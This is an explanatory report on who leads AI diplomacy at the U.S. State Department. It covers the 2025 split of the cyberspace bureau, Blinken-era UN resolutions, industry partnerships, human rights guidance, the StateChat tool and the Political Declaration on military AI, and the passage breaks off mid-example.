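# Who Leads AI Diplomacy at the U.S. State Department

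## The officials and offices responsible for AI, and the 2025 reorganization

Senior officials at the U.S. Department of State have had artificial intelligence (AI) among their duties for several years. They negotiate with other governments over how to govern the technology, promote American AI abroad, and respond when hostile states misuse it. No single official leads all of this. In December 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio shares the work with four officials under him, who sit in two separate chains of command, one for economics and one for arms control. The table lists them alongside the people who held the most similar jobs under Antony Blinken, Secretary from January 2021 to January 2025.

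| Post | Holder in December 2026 | What the post covers | Reports to | Nearest equivalent under Blinken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secretary of State | Marco Rubio | All of the Department's diplomacy | The President | Antony Blinken |
| Under Secretary for Economic Affairs | Jacob Helberg | AI supply chains and the promotion of American AI | The Secretary | Jose W. Fernandez |
| Under Secretary for Arms Control and International Security | Thomas DiNanno | Military AI and threats from new technology | The Secretary | Bonnie Jenkins |
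| Ambassador at Large for Cyberspace and Digital Policy | Adam Cassady | Internet governance, technical standards, the digital economy, foreign cyber aid | Helberg | Nathaniel Fick, who reported to the deputy secretary |
| Senior Bureau Official, Bureau of Emerging Threats | Anny Vu | Cyberattacks, space weapons, misuse of AI | DiNanno | None; Fick's bureau handled cyberattacks |
| Special Envoy for Critical and Emerging Technology | None; the Department largely eliminated the office in 2025 | Formerly strategy on AI, quantum technology and biotechnology | Formerly the Secretary | Seth Center, as deputy and then acting envoy |

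Senior staff have been leaving the Department quickly, but the five officials in the table appear to have stayed. ABC News' *Top Rubio aide becomes the latest senior official to leave* (December 4, 2026) names seven high-level officials who have left or announced their exit since mid-October, including the top lawyer and the head of policy planning, but none of the five.

An official's rank determines how many people stand between that official and a decision. The deputy secretaries rank below the Secretary, followed by the under secretaries, each of whom oversees a group of bureaus. An ambassador at large is responsible for a subject instead of a country and needs Senate confirmation. A senior bureau official, such as Vu, runs a bureau that has no Senate-confirmed head.

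Other parts of the government set much of American AI policy. Rubio is also President Trump's national security adviser and spends much of his time at the White House. *Dan Holler, Rubio's "indispensable" adviser, leaving State Dept* (Caputo, 2026) reported that Holler, the Department's counselor, therefore runs it day to day, and that he plans to leave early in 2027. Sean Cairncross, the White House national cyber director whose departure became public in November 2026, took part in key decisions on AI security, according to *Sean Cairncross out as national cyber director* (Otto, 2026). The Commerce Department licenses exports of advanced chips. Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce under secretary, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July 2026 that "very few" of Nvidia's H200 AI chips had gone to China and Hong Kong, according to *US cyber ambassador nominee Cassady confirmed in Senate* (Matishak,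 2026).

Another department can lead even talks with foreign governments. At a Beijing summit in May 2026, the United States and China agreed to open a new round of talks on AI safety (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in Manhattan that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security, and the Americans kept chip export controls out of the discussion (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Two years earlier, a State Department official had helped lead the American side in such talks.

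### Fick's bureau and the Special Envoy's Office

The Department had a coordinator for cyber issues from 2011. The bureau that Cassady now heads grew out of a later dispute over how much one office should cover. In 2019 members of Congress introduced a bill for a single office to handle international cybersecurity, the digital economy and internet freedom. The Department, then in Trump's first term, wanted a bureau for security alone. *Secretary Pompeo Approves New Cyberspace Security and Emerging Technologies Bureau* (2021) announced the narrower version on January 7, 2021, two weeks before that administration ended. The bureau's head would have reported to the under secretary for arms control, and its projected budget was $20.8 million for a staff of 80, according to the Arms Control Association, a Washington research group.

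Biden's appointees chose the broader design. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had faulted the earlier planning because the Department had not consulted other agencies or shown that data supported its proposal. After doing both, the Department opened the Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy (CDP) in April 2022. *Cyber Diplomacy* (Love-Grayer, 2025), the GAO's testimony to a House subcommittee, describes three policy units: security in cyberspace, communications networks and policy, and digital freedom. A fourth unit handled strategy, communications and foreign aid programs. The Department gave CDP about $24 million, enough for 108 positions, in each of fiscal years 2023 and 2024.

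CDP reported to the deputy secretary, who ranks above the under secretaries, and this gave the bureau priority inside the Department. Defenders of this arrangement also argued that the bureau's work involves military, economic and rights issues, and that a bureau reporting to a single under secretary would tend to favor that official's concerns. Congress wrote the bureau's duties into law in the defense authorization bill for fiscal year 2023, using language from the Cyber Diplomacy Act.

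The Senate confirmed Nathaniel Fick, a retired Marine Corps officer and technology executive, as the first ambassador at large in September 2022. Fick became known mainly for cybersecurity, and he took a hard line with Chinese officials over state-backed intrusions into American infrastructure, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Senate confirms Adam Cassady to run State Department cyberspace bureau*. AI was a smaller part of the job. CDP dealt with it mostly where it overlapped with internet governance, and took part in work with the European Union's Trade and Technology Council on critical and emerging technologies.

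Fick's argument about AI was similar to his argument about networks. The International Cyberspace and Digital Policy Strategy, which the Department released in May 2024, called for "digital solidarity," meaning that governments that want open and secure technology should build it and write its rules together instead of each closing off its own market. On AI, the strategy sought to build internationally on the voluntary commitments that the White House had obtained from leading companies in 2023. In April 2025, when the reorganization had already begun, Love-Grayer told Congress that it was too early to tell whether CDP's actions were producing measurable progress on the strategy.

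The Department's main AI strategists worked outside CDP, in the Office of the Special Envoy for Critical and Emerging Technology. The Department set up the office in January 2023, nine months after CDP opened. The office reported directly to the Secretary, led strategy on AI, quantum technology and biotechnology, and coordinated the Department's internal work on them. Seth Center, a historian who had worked at the National Security Council, was its Deputy Envoy from the start and Acting Special Envoy by May 2024.

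Center held the acting title when he went to Geneva for the first U.S.-China government talks devoted to AI, on May 14, 2024. Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed to the talks when they met in California the previous November. Center and Tarun Chhabra, the National Security Council's senior director for technology, led the American delegation. Yang Tao, a Foreign Ministry official responsible for North America, led the Chinese side. The White House said that the two governments had compared their approaches to AI safety and risk management, and that the Americans had raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese side objected to American restrictions on its AI industry. The meeting produced no joint statement, so its value was in opening a channel of communication. It also shows that the Department under Blinken shared the lead with the White House on the most sensitive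 AI diplomacy.

CDP officials told the GAO that their work overlapped with that of the Special Envoy's Office on issues involving both AI policy and internet governance. They distinguished the two offices by saying that CDP covered cyber and digital matters as a whole, while the Special Envoy's Office used international partnerships to advance work on emerging technology. This distinction leaves considerable room for both offices to claim the same work.

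### How the Department divided the bureau

Rubio announced his reorganization on April 22, 2025. The plan closed 132 offices and eliminated about 15% of domestic staff, according to Nextgov/FCW's *State Department moves cyber and intelligence bureaus under agencywide reorg*. It moved CDP from the deputy secretary to the under secretary for economic growth, a post Helberg now holds as Under Secretary for Economic Affairs. It also created a Bureau of Emerging Threats in the arms control wing to work on cybersecurity and the spread of AI. The Special Envoy's Office did not appear in the plan, Cybersecurity Dive noted that week.

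The Department at first expected CDP to grow by absorbing staff from the Special Envoy's Office and the Office of Science and Technology Cooperation, including AI specialists and scientists with doctorates who worked on quantum computing. A former official described the plan and its failure to Nextgov/FCW for *State Department cuts hit cyber diplomats doing international engagements*. A district court had blocked the layoffs, but the Supreme Court lifted the block in July, and on July 11 the Department cut about 1,350 positions. The cuts largely eliminated both offices before CDP could absorb their staff.

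In the fullest account that month, Cybersecurity Dive reported that the Department had fired all five civil servants in the Special Envoy's Office. Some Foreign Service officers remained there, but their future was unclear. CDP itself lost between nine and 11 people, including five of the eight on its bilateral and regional affairs team and Liesyl Franz, the deputy assistant secretary for international cyberspace security, who could still appeal. The Department also reassigned Jennifer Bachus, who had run CDP since Fick left in January. The Special Envoy's Office had coordinated the Department's AI diplomacy, so its five dismissals probably mattered more for AI than the larger number in CDP.

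The pieces of CDP went to these places:

| Part of CDP | Its work | Where it went |
|---|---|---|
| International Cyberspace Security | Responses to cyberattacks; norms of state behavior | Bureau of Emerging Threats |
| International Information and Communications Policy | Internet governance, technical standards, digital economy | Stayed in CDP |
| Strategy, Programs and Communications: program team | Foreign cyber aid | Stayed in CDP |
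| Strategy, Programs and Communications: the rest | Planning and public outreach | Staff of the under secretary for economic growth |
| Coordinator for Digital Freedom | Human rights and internet freedom | Effectively closed; many staff went to the under secretary for public diplomacy |

Press accounts of the split differ slightly. Matishak and Nextgov/FCW both wrote in August 2026 that the Department had divided CDP into three entities, but named only the Bureau of Emerging Threats. Cybersecurity Dive listed four destinations: two bureaus and the personal staffs of two under secretaries. "Three" most likely refers to chains of command, since the pieces ended up under the under secretaries for economics, arms control and public diplomacy, though neither article says so. Nextgov/FCW also reported in April 2025 that the Department's intelligence bureau would move under Emerging Threats, but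 later descriptions of the new bureau do not include it.

The Bureau of Emerging Threats formally launched in March 2026, almost a year after it was announced. Security Today's *State Department Launches Bureau of Emerging Threats* (2026) lists its five offices as Cybersecurity, Critical Infrastructure Security, Disruptive Technology, Space Security and Threat Assessment. AI most likely falls to the Office of Disruptive Technology, because the Department's deputy spokesperson, Tommy Pigott, referred at the launch to "the misuse of disruptive technology like AI and quantum." A job posting on USAJOBS, the federal recruitment site, also lists AI among the fields in which the bureau "identifies and counters emerging threats." The mandate described in these sources is to deal with other people's harmful uses of AI, with no mention of agreeing on common rules or selling American systems.

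Vu is a career diplomat who came to the job from Beijing after serving as chargé d'affaires, the person in charge of an embassy when no ambassador is present. Earlier posts included deputy China coordinator and, in Trump's first term, senior director for international organizations at the National Security Council, according to a Space Symposium biography. JNS's *US State Department launches Bureau of Emerging Threats* reported that the other two leaders named at the launch, Jan Piechowski and Mary Bischoping, had last worked on public diplomacy in Latin America and on Afghanistan and Pakistan. The leadership therefore knows China and the Department, but would have to rely on staff for technical knowledge. The Department did not disclose the bureau's size or budget, or how it would work with the agencies that already defend American networks, according to Computer Weekly's *US government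 launches Bureau of Emerging Threats*.

The new security bureau, which covers cyberspace and emerging technology and reports to the under secretary for arms control, is very similar to the one Pompeo approved in January 2021.

### The argument over the split

Critics complained first about rank. A week after Rubio's announcement, Love-Grayer told the House subcommittee that the direct line to the deputy secretary had given the ambassador "more direct influence and the ability to get leadership support on major decisions." It had also helped in dealing with the heads of other agencies, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Watchdog cites potential improvements for State's cyber diplomacy office amid agency reorg*. This is the best evidence available on the point, but the GAO drew heavily on interviews with the Department's own officials, including Fick, who had an obvious interest in the bureau's standing.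 It also did not compare results with and without the direct line.

Keith Self, the Texas Republican who chaired the hearing, questioned how much authority CDP's standing had given it. He said the Department had agreed to a United Nations cybercrime treaty against the bureau's recommendations. His objection is fair, because access to the deputy secretary let CDP make its case but did not guarantee that the Department would follow its advice.

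Defenders and critics of the reorganization both cited duplication. A department spokesperson said that many of the offices due to close had outlived their purpose or drifted from it, and that others were "simply duplicative." That had some basis for AI, since CDP officials had themselves described overlap. But Chris Painter, the top American cyber diplomat from 2011 to 2017, called separate reporting chains "a recipe for turf wars," and Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations predicted the same fragmentation that CDP had existed to fix. William Keating, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said the plan would create the duplication that the administration wanted to avoid. Closing the Special Envoy's Office did remove one overlap. But the Department then put AI threats under DiNanno and left AI standards and commerce under Helberg, so a question such as how to keep a partner country's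 AI data centers secure now falls under both. Only Rubio or a deputy can settle a dispute between the two under secretaries, and no public audit has yet examined how often that happens.

The loss of expertise is the critics' strongest point, because it holds regardless of how one thinks the Department should be organized. The Department said it was streamlining, but it had first planned to keep the AI and quantum specialists and move them into CDP. Their dismissal therefore looks more like a by-product of the layoffs than a judgment that they were no longer needed. CyberScoop's *By gutting its cyber staff, State Department ignores congressional directives*, an opinion piece from the summer of 2025, argued that such people would find better-paid work and not return, and that rebuilding would take years.

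The same piece noted that Rubio had voted for the Cyber Diplomacy Act as a senator. Senator Angus King of Maine, who had co-chaired the commission that first proposed CDP, said that splitting its portfolio to focus on economics would contradict the statute. Painter called the plan "the opposite of what was mandated."

Some security specialists outside the government supported the new bureau. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Computer Weekly that adversaries already use cyberattacks, space systems and AI as primary tools of state power. He called it "the right instinct" to place all three with arms control, which puts them in the same strategic discussions as nuclear weapons. His argument supports the split and answers Painter's worry that hard security questions would get less attention under an economic official, since most of those questions have moved to DiNanno. It answers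 that worry less well for CDP, which did not move. Krell also said his approval depended on the bureau having enough resources and working faster than diplomats usually do. David Small of Xcape, another security firm, expected the bureau to produce sanctions and treaties more than technical help, and compared hiring cyber experts into the Department to asking a career diplomat to debug a crashed computer.

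### What Cassady controls

CDP went without a Senate-confirmed head for more than a year and a half. Trump's nominee, Adam Cassady, testified on April 16, 2026. He was deputy administrator of the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, the Commerce Department agency that advises the President on telecommunications, and had earlier worked at the Federal Communications Commission. In *Statement of Adam Cassady* (2026), he called CDP central to "aligning our diplomacy with our economic and security priorities." He described its work as securing supply chains, promoting trusted technology, defending an open internet and shaping international standards. He mentioned AI once, first in a list of technologies that he said would shape productivity and military power for decades. He wanted diplomacy to protect American innovation from discriminatory regulation abroad and from rules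 that force companies to store data locally. He did not mention that the Department had divided the bureau.

The Senate confirmed Cassady on August 7, 2026, by 51 votes to 47, in a single vote on more than 70 nominees. The margin is therefore weak evidence of what senators thought of him. He had faced few hard questions at his hearing.

Cassady's authority is smaller than Fick's, though nobody has published its exact limits. The title is the same, and under the arrangement the GAO described, whoever held it was the Department's principal official on cyberspace policy and an adviser to the Secretary. His bureau now has two main parts, the communications policy division and the foreign aid team. The people who respond to cyberattacks work for Vu. Cassady reports to Rubio through Helberg, who has AI initiatives of his own. Matishak wrote that it was unclear how much influence Cassady would have,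 and Nextgov/FCW wrote that his purview was "not entirely clear." It is unclear whether an ambassador for cyberspace can direct a cybersecurity office in another under secretary's chain, or only consult it.

At the hearing, senators asked Cassady whether the United States should send advanced chips to China. He said he did not yet have a strong view but would "very, very quickly develop one."

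## Blinken's AI programme: the UN resolution, development aid and human rights guidance

Antony Blinken wanted governments to agree on common rules for civilian AI and poorer countries to get more use out of the technology. In a speech in New York on September 23, *Secretary Antony J. Blinken at the Advancing Sustainable Development* (Blinken, 2024), he called international rules and norms the foundation for making AI "inclusive." By this he meant that more people could adapt AI to their own problems, and that companies and civil society would help governments decide how to govern it. He also said wider access was "not an act of generosity," because it served the national interest and American firms and investors.

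### What "digital solidarity" asked of diplomats

The US State Department set out this approach most fully in its *United States International Cyberspace & Digital Policy Strategy*, which Blinken introduced in May 2024. Digital solidarity meant writing rules together and helping partners build their own capacity. The Department credited the idea to Pablo Chavez, who had proposed it in a 2022 article. The rival idea was "digital sovereignty," in which a country keeps its data at home and favors its own suppliers. The Department complained that some close allies had embraced it.

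The strategy tasked diplomats with winning wider acceptance of an AI code of conduct that the G7 group of rich democracies had released in October 2023, including by bringing in countries and companies from outside the group. The code grew out of the White House's voluntary commitments, which seven companies had accepted that July and eight more in September. Under the code, developers of advanced AI should look for risks before and after release, publish what their systems can and cannot do, and help users recognize AI-generated content.

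The Department also planned to lead an interagency task force on detecting and labeling synthetic content, and it was working with the Department of Homeland Security to help other countries prepare for AI-related failures of critical infrastructure. The Political Declaration covered military AI separately.

Some of these instructions were in tension. Diplomats were to ask other governments to help govern AI while arguing against digital services taxes, rules on local data storage and other measures that hurt American technology companies. The Department conceded that its message depended partly on "consistency and action at home." This was a weakness, because the United States had no general AI law and the commitments it promoted abroad were voluntary for its own companies.

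### The two UN resolutions

The program reached its broadest agreement at the United Nations, two months before the strategy. The U.S. Mission to the UN, which is part of the State Department, negotiated it under Ambassador Linda Thomas-Greenfield. American negotiators talked with the UN's 193 members for more than three months and took suggestions from 120 of them, according to unnamed sources in CoinGeek's *US spearheads AI for good resolution at the UN*.

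The General Assembly adopted the text, resolution 78/265, by consensus on March 21, 2024. AP's *UN adopts resolution backing efforts to ensure artificial intelligence is safe* reported that the resolution had 123 co-sponsors besides the United States, including China. Adoption by consensus means that no country objected strongly enough to force a vote, which is a lower bar than active support.

The resolution calls for respect for human rights in the design, development, deployment and use of AI (Mishra, 2024, *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*). It urges states to develop rules for safe AI with companies, researchers, civil society and the media. It also urges them to help developing countries gain access to the technology and improve digital literacy (UN DESA, *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*). In the most demanding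 passage, the Assembly calls on states to stop using AI systems that cannot operate in line with human rights law or that pose "undue risks" to those rights.

The resolution is non-binding, creates no inspector or penalty, and leaves each government to judge which risks are undue. It covers only AI "in the non-military domain," which removed the issue most likely to divide the large powers. Thomas-Greenfield called it "just the first step" in DW's *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution* (2024).

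The United States got the principle that human rights apply to AI into a UN resolution that every member let pass. But the Chinese government, which the Department's own strategy accused of running a massive surveillance system, was able to co-sponsor it without changing anything.

China proposed its own resolution a little over three months later. The Assembly adopted it on July 1, again by consensus and with American support. More than 140 countries co-sponsored it, according to AllMind AI's *Priorities for U.S. Participation in International AI Capacity-Building*, a summary of an article in the national security publication Lawfare.

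| | U.S.-led resolution, March 2024 | China-led resolution, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Main subject | Safe, secure and trustworthy AI, including access for developing countries | Helping developing countries build the capacity to make and use AI |
| Co-sponsors | 123 | More than 140 |
| Legal force | None | None |
| Military AI | Excluded | Excluded |
| Most pointed request | Stop using AI that cannot comply with human rights law | Provide a "non-discriminatory business environment" for AI |

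The two texts overlap considerably, and American diplomats presented the Chinese one as building on theirs. However, the line about a non-discriminatory business environment served a Chinese interest, because China regards American limits on chip exports and technology investment as discrimination. Many countries backed both texts, so the difference in co-sponsors is weak evidence of how popular the two governments were. But it suggests that developing countries were at least as interested in getting AI as in regulating it, and Blinken's next initiative tried to meet that demand.

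### The partnership with eight companies

At the September 2024 event in New York, Blinken launched the Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI (PGIAI). Its members were the State Department, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. (Nvidia's announcement also named Apple, but the Department's did not.) Blinken described the work as "compute, capacity, and context." Compute meant access to AI models and the computing power to run them, capacity meant training, and context meant data in local languages and about local conditions.

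The pledges below come from the US State Department's *United States and Eight Companies Launch the Partnership for Global Inclusivity* (2024).

| Member | Sum announced | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
| State Department | $10 million, "subject to the availability of funds" | Access to AI, including computing credits |
| State Department | $23 million, "working with Congress" | AI governance, human rights, exchanges and related programs |
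| Amazon | $10 million | Credits for its cloud service |
| Anthropic | Up to $1 million | Access to its Claude models for government projects |
| Google | $120 million, of which $10 million for this partnership | AI education and training |
| IBM | Up to $45 million by the end of 2028 | Expertise and technology for environmental projects |
| Meta | More than $10 million over 2024 and 2025 | Grants, training and advertising credits tied to its open models |
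| Microsoft | More than $12 billion over 2024 and 2025 | Data centers, connectivity and training in developing countries |
| Nvidia | $10 million a year | Training for developers |
| OpenAI | An initial $1 million | Credits for its models |

The Department put the total at "more than $100 million" without explaining the sum. If Google is counted at $10 million, Nvidia's training for one year and Microsoft not at all, the companies' pledges come to about $87 million, and the Department's $33 million brings the total to $120 million. Microsoft's $12 billion was mostly commercial investment in its own data centers, and IBM was extending an existing program. Much of the rest was credits for the donors' own products. Credits can be very useful to a small health charity that needs a language model, but they cost the donor less than their face value and help it find customers.

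Over $12 million of the Department's $23 million was for programs that use AI to support democracy, human and labor rights, and justice. About $5 million was for education and exchanges, and over $3 million for detecting false information and preventing online hate from leading to violence against religious minorities. Smaller sums would fund AI work at the U.S. Agency for International Development (USAID) and help members of the Organization of American States write AI policies.

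Little of this can be traced after January 2025. The US State Department's *Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI*, a one-page flyer sent to embassies with a cable, invited project proposals by January 31. YÖK (2025), Turkey's higher education council, advertised the call on January 17 and mentioned the $10 million. Vota (2025), in *Apply Now*, thought the call was probably for Anthropic's credits, because it was open only to applicants who needed access to Claude. Project leaders also had to be affiliated with a government.

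Trump took office on January 20, 11 days before the deadline, and paused foreign aid the same day. The Department then told its grantees to stop work on most aid projects worldwide, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *America adrift*. Devex's *How US aid obligations fell by 65% in 2025* puts American aid commitments for 2025 at about $19.4 billion, 65% less than the year before. The administration also closed USAID, which had helped write a guide to using AI in development that Blinken released with the partnership.

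Lawfare later described the partnership's status as unclear. A research agenda that Blinken had announced the same day to encourage joint studies of AI's social and economic effects was no longer operating. The Department does not appear to have named any project that won support in the January call. Its own $33 million had depended on available funds or on Congress, so most of it was probably never spent.

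The companies could continue without the Department. Google had pledged $120 million to a "Global AI Opportunity Fund," and at least one program with a similar name continued. AVPN's *AI Opportunity Fund* (2025) invited organizations in Vietnam to apply for money from Google's charitable arm and the Asian Development Bank to teach workers basic AI skills. But AVPN, a network of funders in Asia, did not connect its program to the partnership, so the program is weak evidence that Google kept its pledge and even weaker evidence that Blinken's diplomacy was the reason.

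### The human rights profile

Blinken's team also wrote guidance for organizations that already had AI or were about to buy it. CDP published the State Department's *Risk Management Profile for Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* on July 25, 2024. The profile starts from the premise that human rights are a shared global standard for judging how AI affects people, but that many who build and run AI do not know them well. Engineers already had a framework for managing AI risk, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, published in 2023. The State Department applied that framework to human rights, for use by governments, companies and civil society (Shin, 2024).

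NIST divides AI risk management into four functions. "Govern" covers who is responsible and what rules they follow, and it applies to the other three. "Map" means working out how an organization will use a system and whom it could harm. "Measure" means testing how likely and how serious those harms are. "Manage" means deciding what to do about them, which can include not using the system.

An invented example shows how the method works. An interior ministry wants to buy face recognition software for the cameras in its main railway station, to find people wanted for serious crimes.

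1. **Govern.** Before asking for bids, the ministry names an official who can stop the purchase. It requires a human rights review and sets up a way for people to complain.
2. **Map.** Officials list everyone whom the cameras will scan, which is every passenger. They identify the rights at stake, such as privacy, freedom of assembly and freedom from discrimination. They also consider misuse. A tool that finds fugitives can find journalists or protesters just as easily if someone changes the watch list.
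3. **Measure.** The ministry tests the software in the station's own lighting and compares error rates between groups. Say that 100,000 people pass through each day, 20 of them wanted. The software spots 18 of the 20 and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 of the others. That gives about 118 alerts a day, of which about 100, or 85%, point to an innocent person.
4. **Manage.** Officials could require a person to check every alert, let only a court add names to the list, and delete all other scans at once. If protesters would still stay away from the square outside the station, the right decision may be to buy nothing.

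The last step matters because software that never made a mistake would be even better at tracking the opposition. An ordinary technical review could miss this risk, and catching it is the main thing a human rights review adds.

In *Letter from Senators Welch and Durbin on the Use of AI* (Welch and Durbin, 2024), Peter Welch and Richard Durbin, two Democratic-caucus senators, welcomed the profile as "a critical first step in protecting vulnerable populations." Jeffrey Wells, a visiting fellow at George Mason University's law school, thought it read as if the United States did not want to lead on AI and human rights, in *A Critical Look at the State Department's Risk Management Profile* (Wells, 2024). Nobody has to follow the profile, and the governments most likely to abuse a surveillance tool are the least likely to follow it. It is more useful to a well-meaning buyer, or to a donor that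 can make the review a condition of funding.

In September 2024 the Department also took a step toward binding rules when Deputy Secretary Richard Verma traveled to Vilnius to sign the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights. The Department's spokesperson, Miller (2024), described it as the first treaty to set a shared baseline for governments' use of AI. A country that signs a treaty is not bound by it until it ratifies it.

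In January 2025 the profile was still on the US State Department's main website, under CDP, but by September 2025 it had moved to a separate site that archives the Department's pages from the Biden years. The Department does not seem to have formally withdrawn or replaced it, and anyone can still use it. But American diplomats have little reason to promote it, because the Department has effectively closed the office that worked on digital freedom and Trump rejected international regulation of AI in 2026.

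### AI inside the Department

The Department's own use of AI fared much better under the new administration. Blinken's Department released its first AI strategy in 2023. govCDOIQ's *Department of State Enterprise AI Strategy* lists its four goals as secure infrastructure, a workforce culture that accepts AI, responsible use and innovation.

The official in charge is the Chief Data and AI Officer, who does not negotiate with other countries. The officer runs the Center for Analytics, which the Department created in 2019 to bring data into its decisions, according to a machine-compiled version of the US State Department's *Department of State Generative AI Playbook* (2026). In one early project, staff used AI to translate and pull data from more than 115,000 documents, which the Department estimates saved 76,500 hours of work.

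A March 2024 memo from the White House budget office gave the AI half of the job a firmer basis. It required agencies to appoint a chief AI officer within 60 days, write an AI strategy and list their uses of AI every year, according to AGORA's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The Trump administration replaced the memo in 2025 but kept the requirement for a chief AI officer.

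Matthew Graviss held the post under Blinken and left in February 2025 after more than four years at the Department (Government Executive, 2025). Amy Ritualo was doing the job on an acting basis by April 2026, when FedScoop covered a talk she gave, and still was in July. The title may have changed since. *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) reports that an October 2026 cable told staff to replace "AI" with "super intelligence" in emails, speeches, websites and official titles, but not in legal language or historical records.

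The Center's best-known product is StateChat, a chatbot that employees can use with sensitive but unclassified information. *How the State Department Is Putting Generative AI to Work*, from the government's Technology Modernization Fund, puts the fund's investment at $18.2 million. The Center built StateChat partly because of the volume of paperwork. In 2023, the Department's staff produced an average of 6,300 cables a day.

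StateChat began with 150 testers, expanded to 8,000, and had 23,000 users by the end of its first quarter of full operation, according to Smith (2026), in *State Department Publishes Generative AI Playbook Built Around StateChat Rollout*. It had between 45,000 and 50,000 users by September 2025 and more than 62,000 by June 2026, a little over three-quarters of a workforce of about 80,000. The "98% adoption" that officials also cite is the share of diplomatic posts where someone uses the tool, according to MeriTalk's *State Dept Releases GenAI Playbook* (2026).

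Kelly Fletcher, the Department's chief information officer, told Government Executive that she had "wildly underestimated" how much training and conversation AI would need, and that she was still getting questions about whether staff were allowed to use the chatbot. The Department had trained roughly 55,000 people by October 2026, according to *How the State Department is Putting AI to Work* (2026), a Nextgov/FCW page promoting a vendor-sponsored webcast.

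The evidence that StateChat saves time is weaker than the evidence that people use it. The Department surveyed users in August and September 2025 and got 2,706 usable responses. Among regular users, 90% reported saving time, and the average saving was 1.6 hours per week for each task. But the survey was voluntary, and people who like a tool are more likely to answer questions about it. The Department warned against drawing statistical conclusions from the results. Regular users who saved no time blamed the quality of the answers, the work of checking them and poor integration with their other software.

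The fund's larger claims need similar caution. It reports that the most common uses save 20,000 hours a week, or about one million hours a year, yet it projects savings of nearly two million hours for 2026. Less common uses or rapid growth could explain the difference, but the fund does not give its calculation.

In June 2025, Reuters' *US State Department cable says agency using AI* reported that the Department would also use StateChat to help choose the Foreign Service officers who sit on promotion panels. The chatbot would not choose whom to promote, but a panel's members can affect a diplomat's career.

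In July 2026 the Department published its generative AI playbook so other agencies could copy the approach. According to Nextgov/FCW's *State department releases playbook for generative AI* (2026), the main advice is to set rules for data and AI first, then run small pilots and expand the ones that work. The playbook also advises agencies to build a shared platform that can hold many tools instead of a single chatbot.

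A shared platform makes it easier to replace the underlying model, which the Department had to do after Trump told agencies to cancel their contracts with Anthropic, one of Blinken's eight partners. It switched StateChat from Claude to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, an older model. The switch moved the cutoff for the chatbot's built-in knowledge back from June 2025 to May 2024, according to Briefly's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat*.

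## The Political Declaration on military use of AI

The State Department kept military AI separate from its civilian work at the UN. Bonnie Jenkins, Blinken's Under Secretary for Arms Control and International Security, was responsible for it because her post oversees the diplomats who negotiate limits on weapons. Rules for military AI require similar skills, such as agreeing on wording with defense ministries and persuading other governments to accept it. The Pentagon had the technical knowledge and its own policies, including a directive on autonomous weapons updated in January 2023. Jenkins had to get other countries to adopt similar policies.

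### Recruiting other governments

On February 16, 2023, at the first international summit on military AI in The Hague, Jenkins presented the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding list of good practices. "We invite all states to join us," she said, according to Malay Mail (2023). The Netherlands organized the summit with South Korea. About 2,000 people attended, and 57 states agreed on a separate "Call to Action," as Just Security reported. The 57 included China but not Russia.

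The declaration began as a statement by the United States alone. The Department revised it after consulting other governments, and Vice President Kamala Harris announced on November 1 that 32 states had endorsed it, according to Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. The number reached 47 later that month, Vergun reported for the Pentagon in *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*. By March 2024, 54 states had endorsed the declaration, and by late November, 58 had.

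Many endorsers were American allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan and South Korea, but the U.S. State Department's (2023) list also included Liberia, Libya, Malawi and Morocco. China and Russia, America's two main military rivals, never endorsed the declaration. Neither did India, nor Israel, a close American partner whose military uses AI to help select targets.

The State Department held the first full meeting of endorsing states on March 19 and 20, 2024. It drew 161 participants from 60 countries, at least six of which had not endorsed the text. Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) says the endorsers planned three working groups on testing, accountability and oversight, to be chaired by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States.

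### What the text asks of armed forces

The February version had 12 points and the November version has ten. The table groups the ten by purpose.

| Purpose | What a state should do | Main change since February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Use legal reviews and other steps to keep military AI within international law; consider how AI could help protect civilians | The point about protecting civilians is new |
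| Responsibility | Adopt principles for military AI; have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses; make sure staff take "appropriate care" | The February text had included "appropriate levels of human judgment" in such care |
| Design | Give each system well-defined uses; minimize unintended bias; let the state's own defense staff audit methods and data | The February text did not name the auditors |
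| Testing | Test each system throughout its life; check that systems which keep learning do not lose their safety features | The check on safety features is more explicit |
| Training | Teach the people who use or approve a system what it can and cannot do, so that they do not trust it too readily | Little change |
| Failure | Have safeguards against unintended behavior, such as the ability to switch a system off | Switching off was a requirement in February and is now an example |

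The largest change was the removal of the declaration's most specific limit, which concerned nuclear weapons. In February the Department had asked states to keep "human control and involvement" in every action critical to a decision to use them. It removed that sentence before November, probably because nearly all the governments it was recruiting had no nuclear weapons, and some may not have wanted to endorse a text that treated nuclear use as a normal sovereign decision. The United States kept the rule as its own policy, which it had adopted in its 2022 nuclear policy review, and Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

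Most of the other edits also made the text easier to accept. The Lieber Institute and beSpacific's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) reproduce the opening of both versions, which places military AI "within a responsible human chain of command and control." This wording makes people answerable for what a system does but does not require a person to approve each attack.

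Suppose an army buys software that scans drone video and proposes buildings to bomb because they look like rocket depots. An army that followed the declaration would do roughly this:

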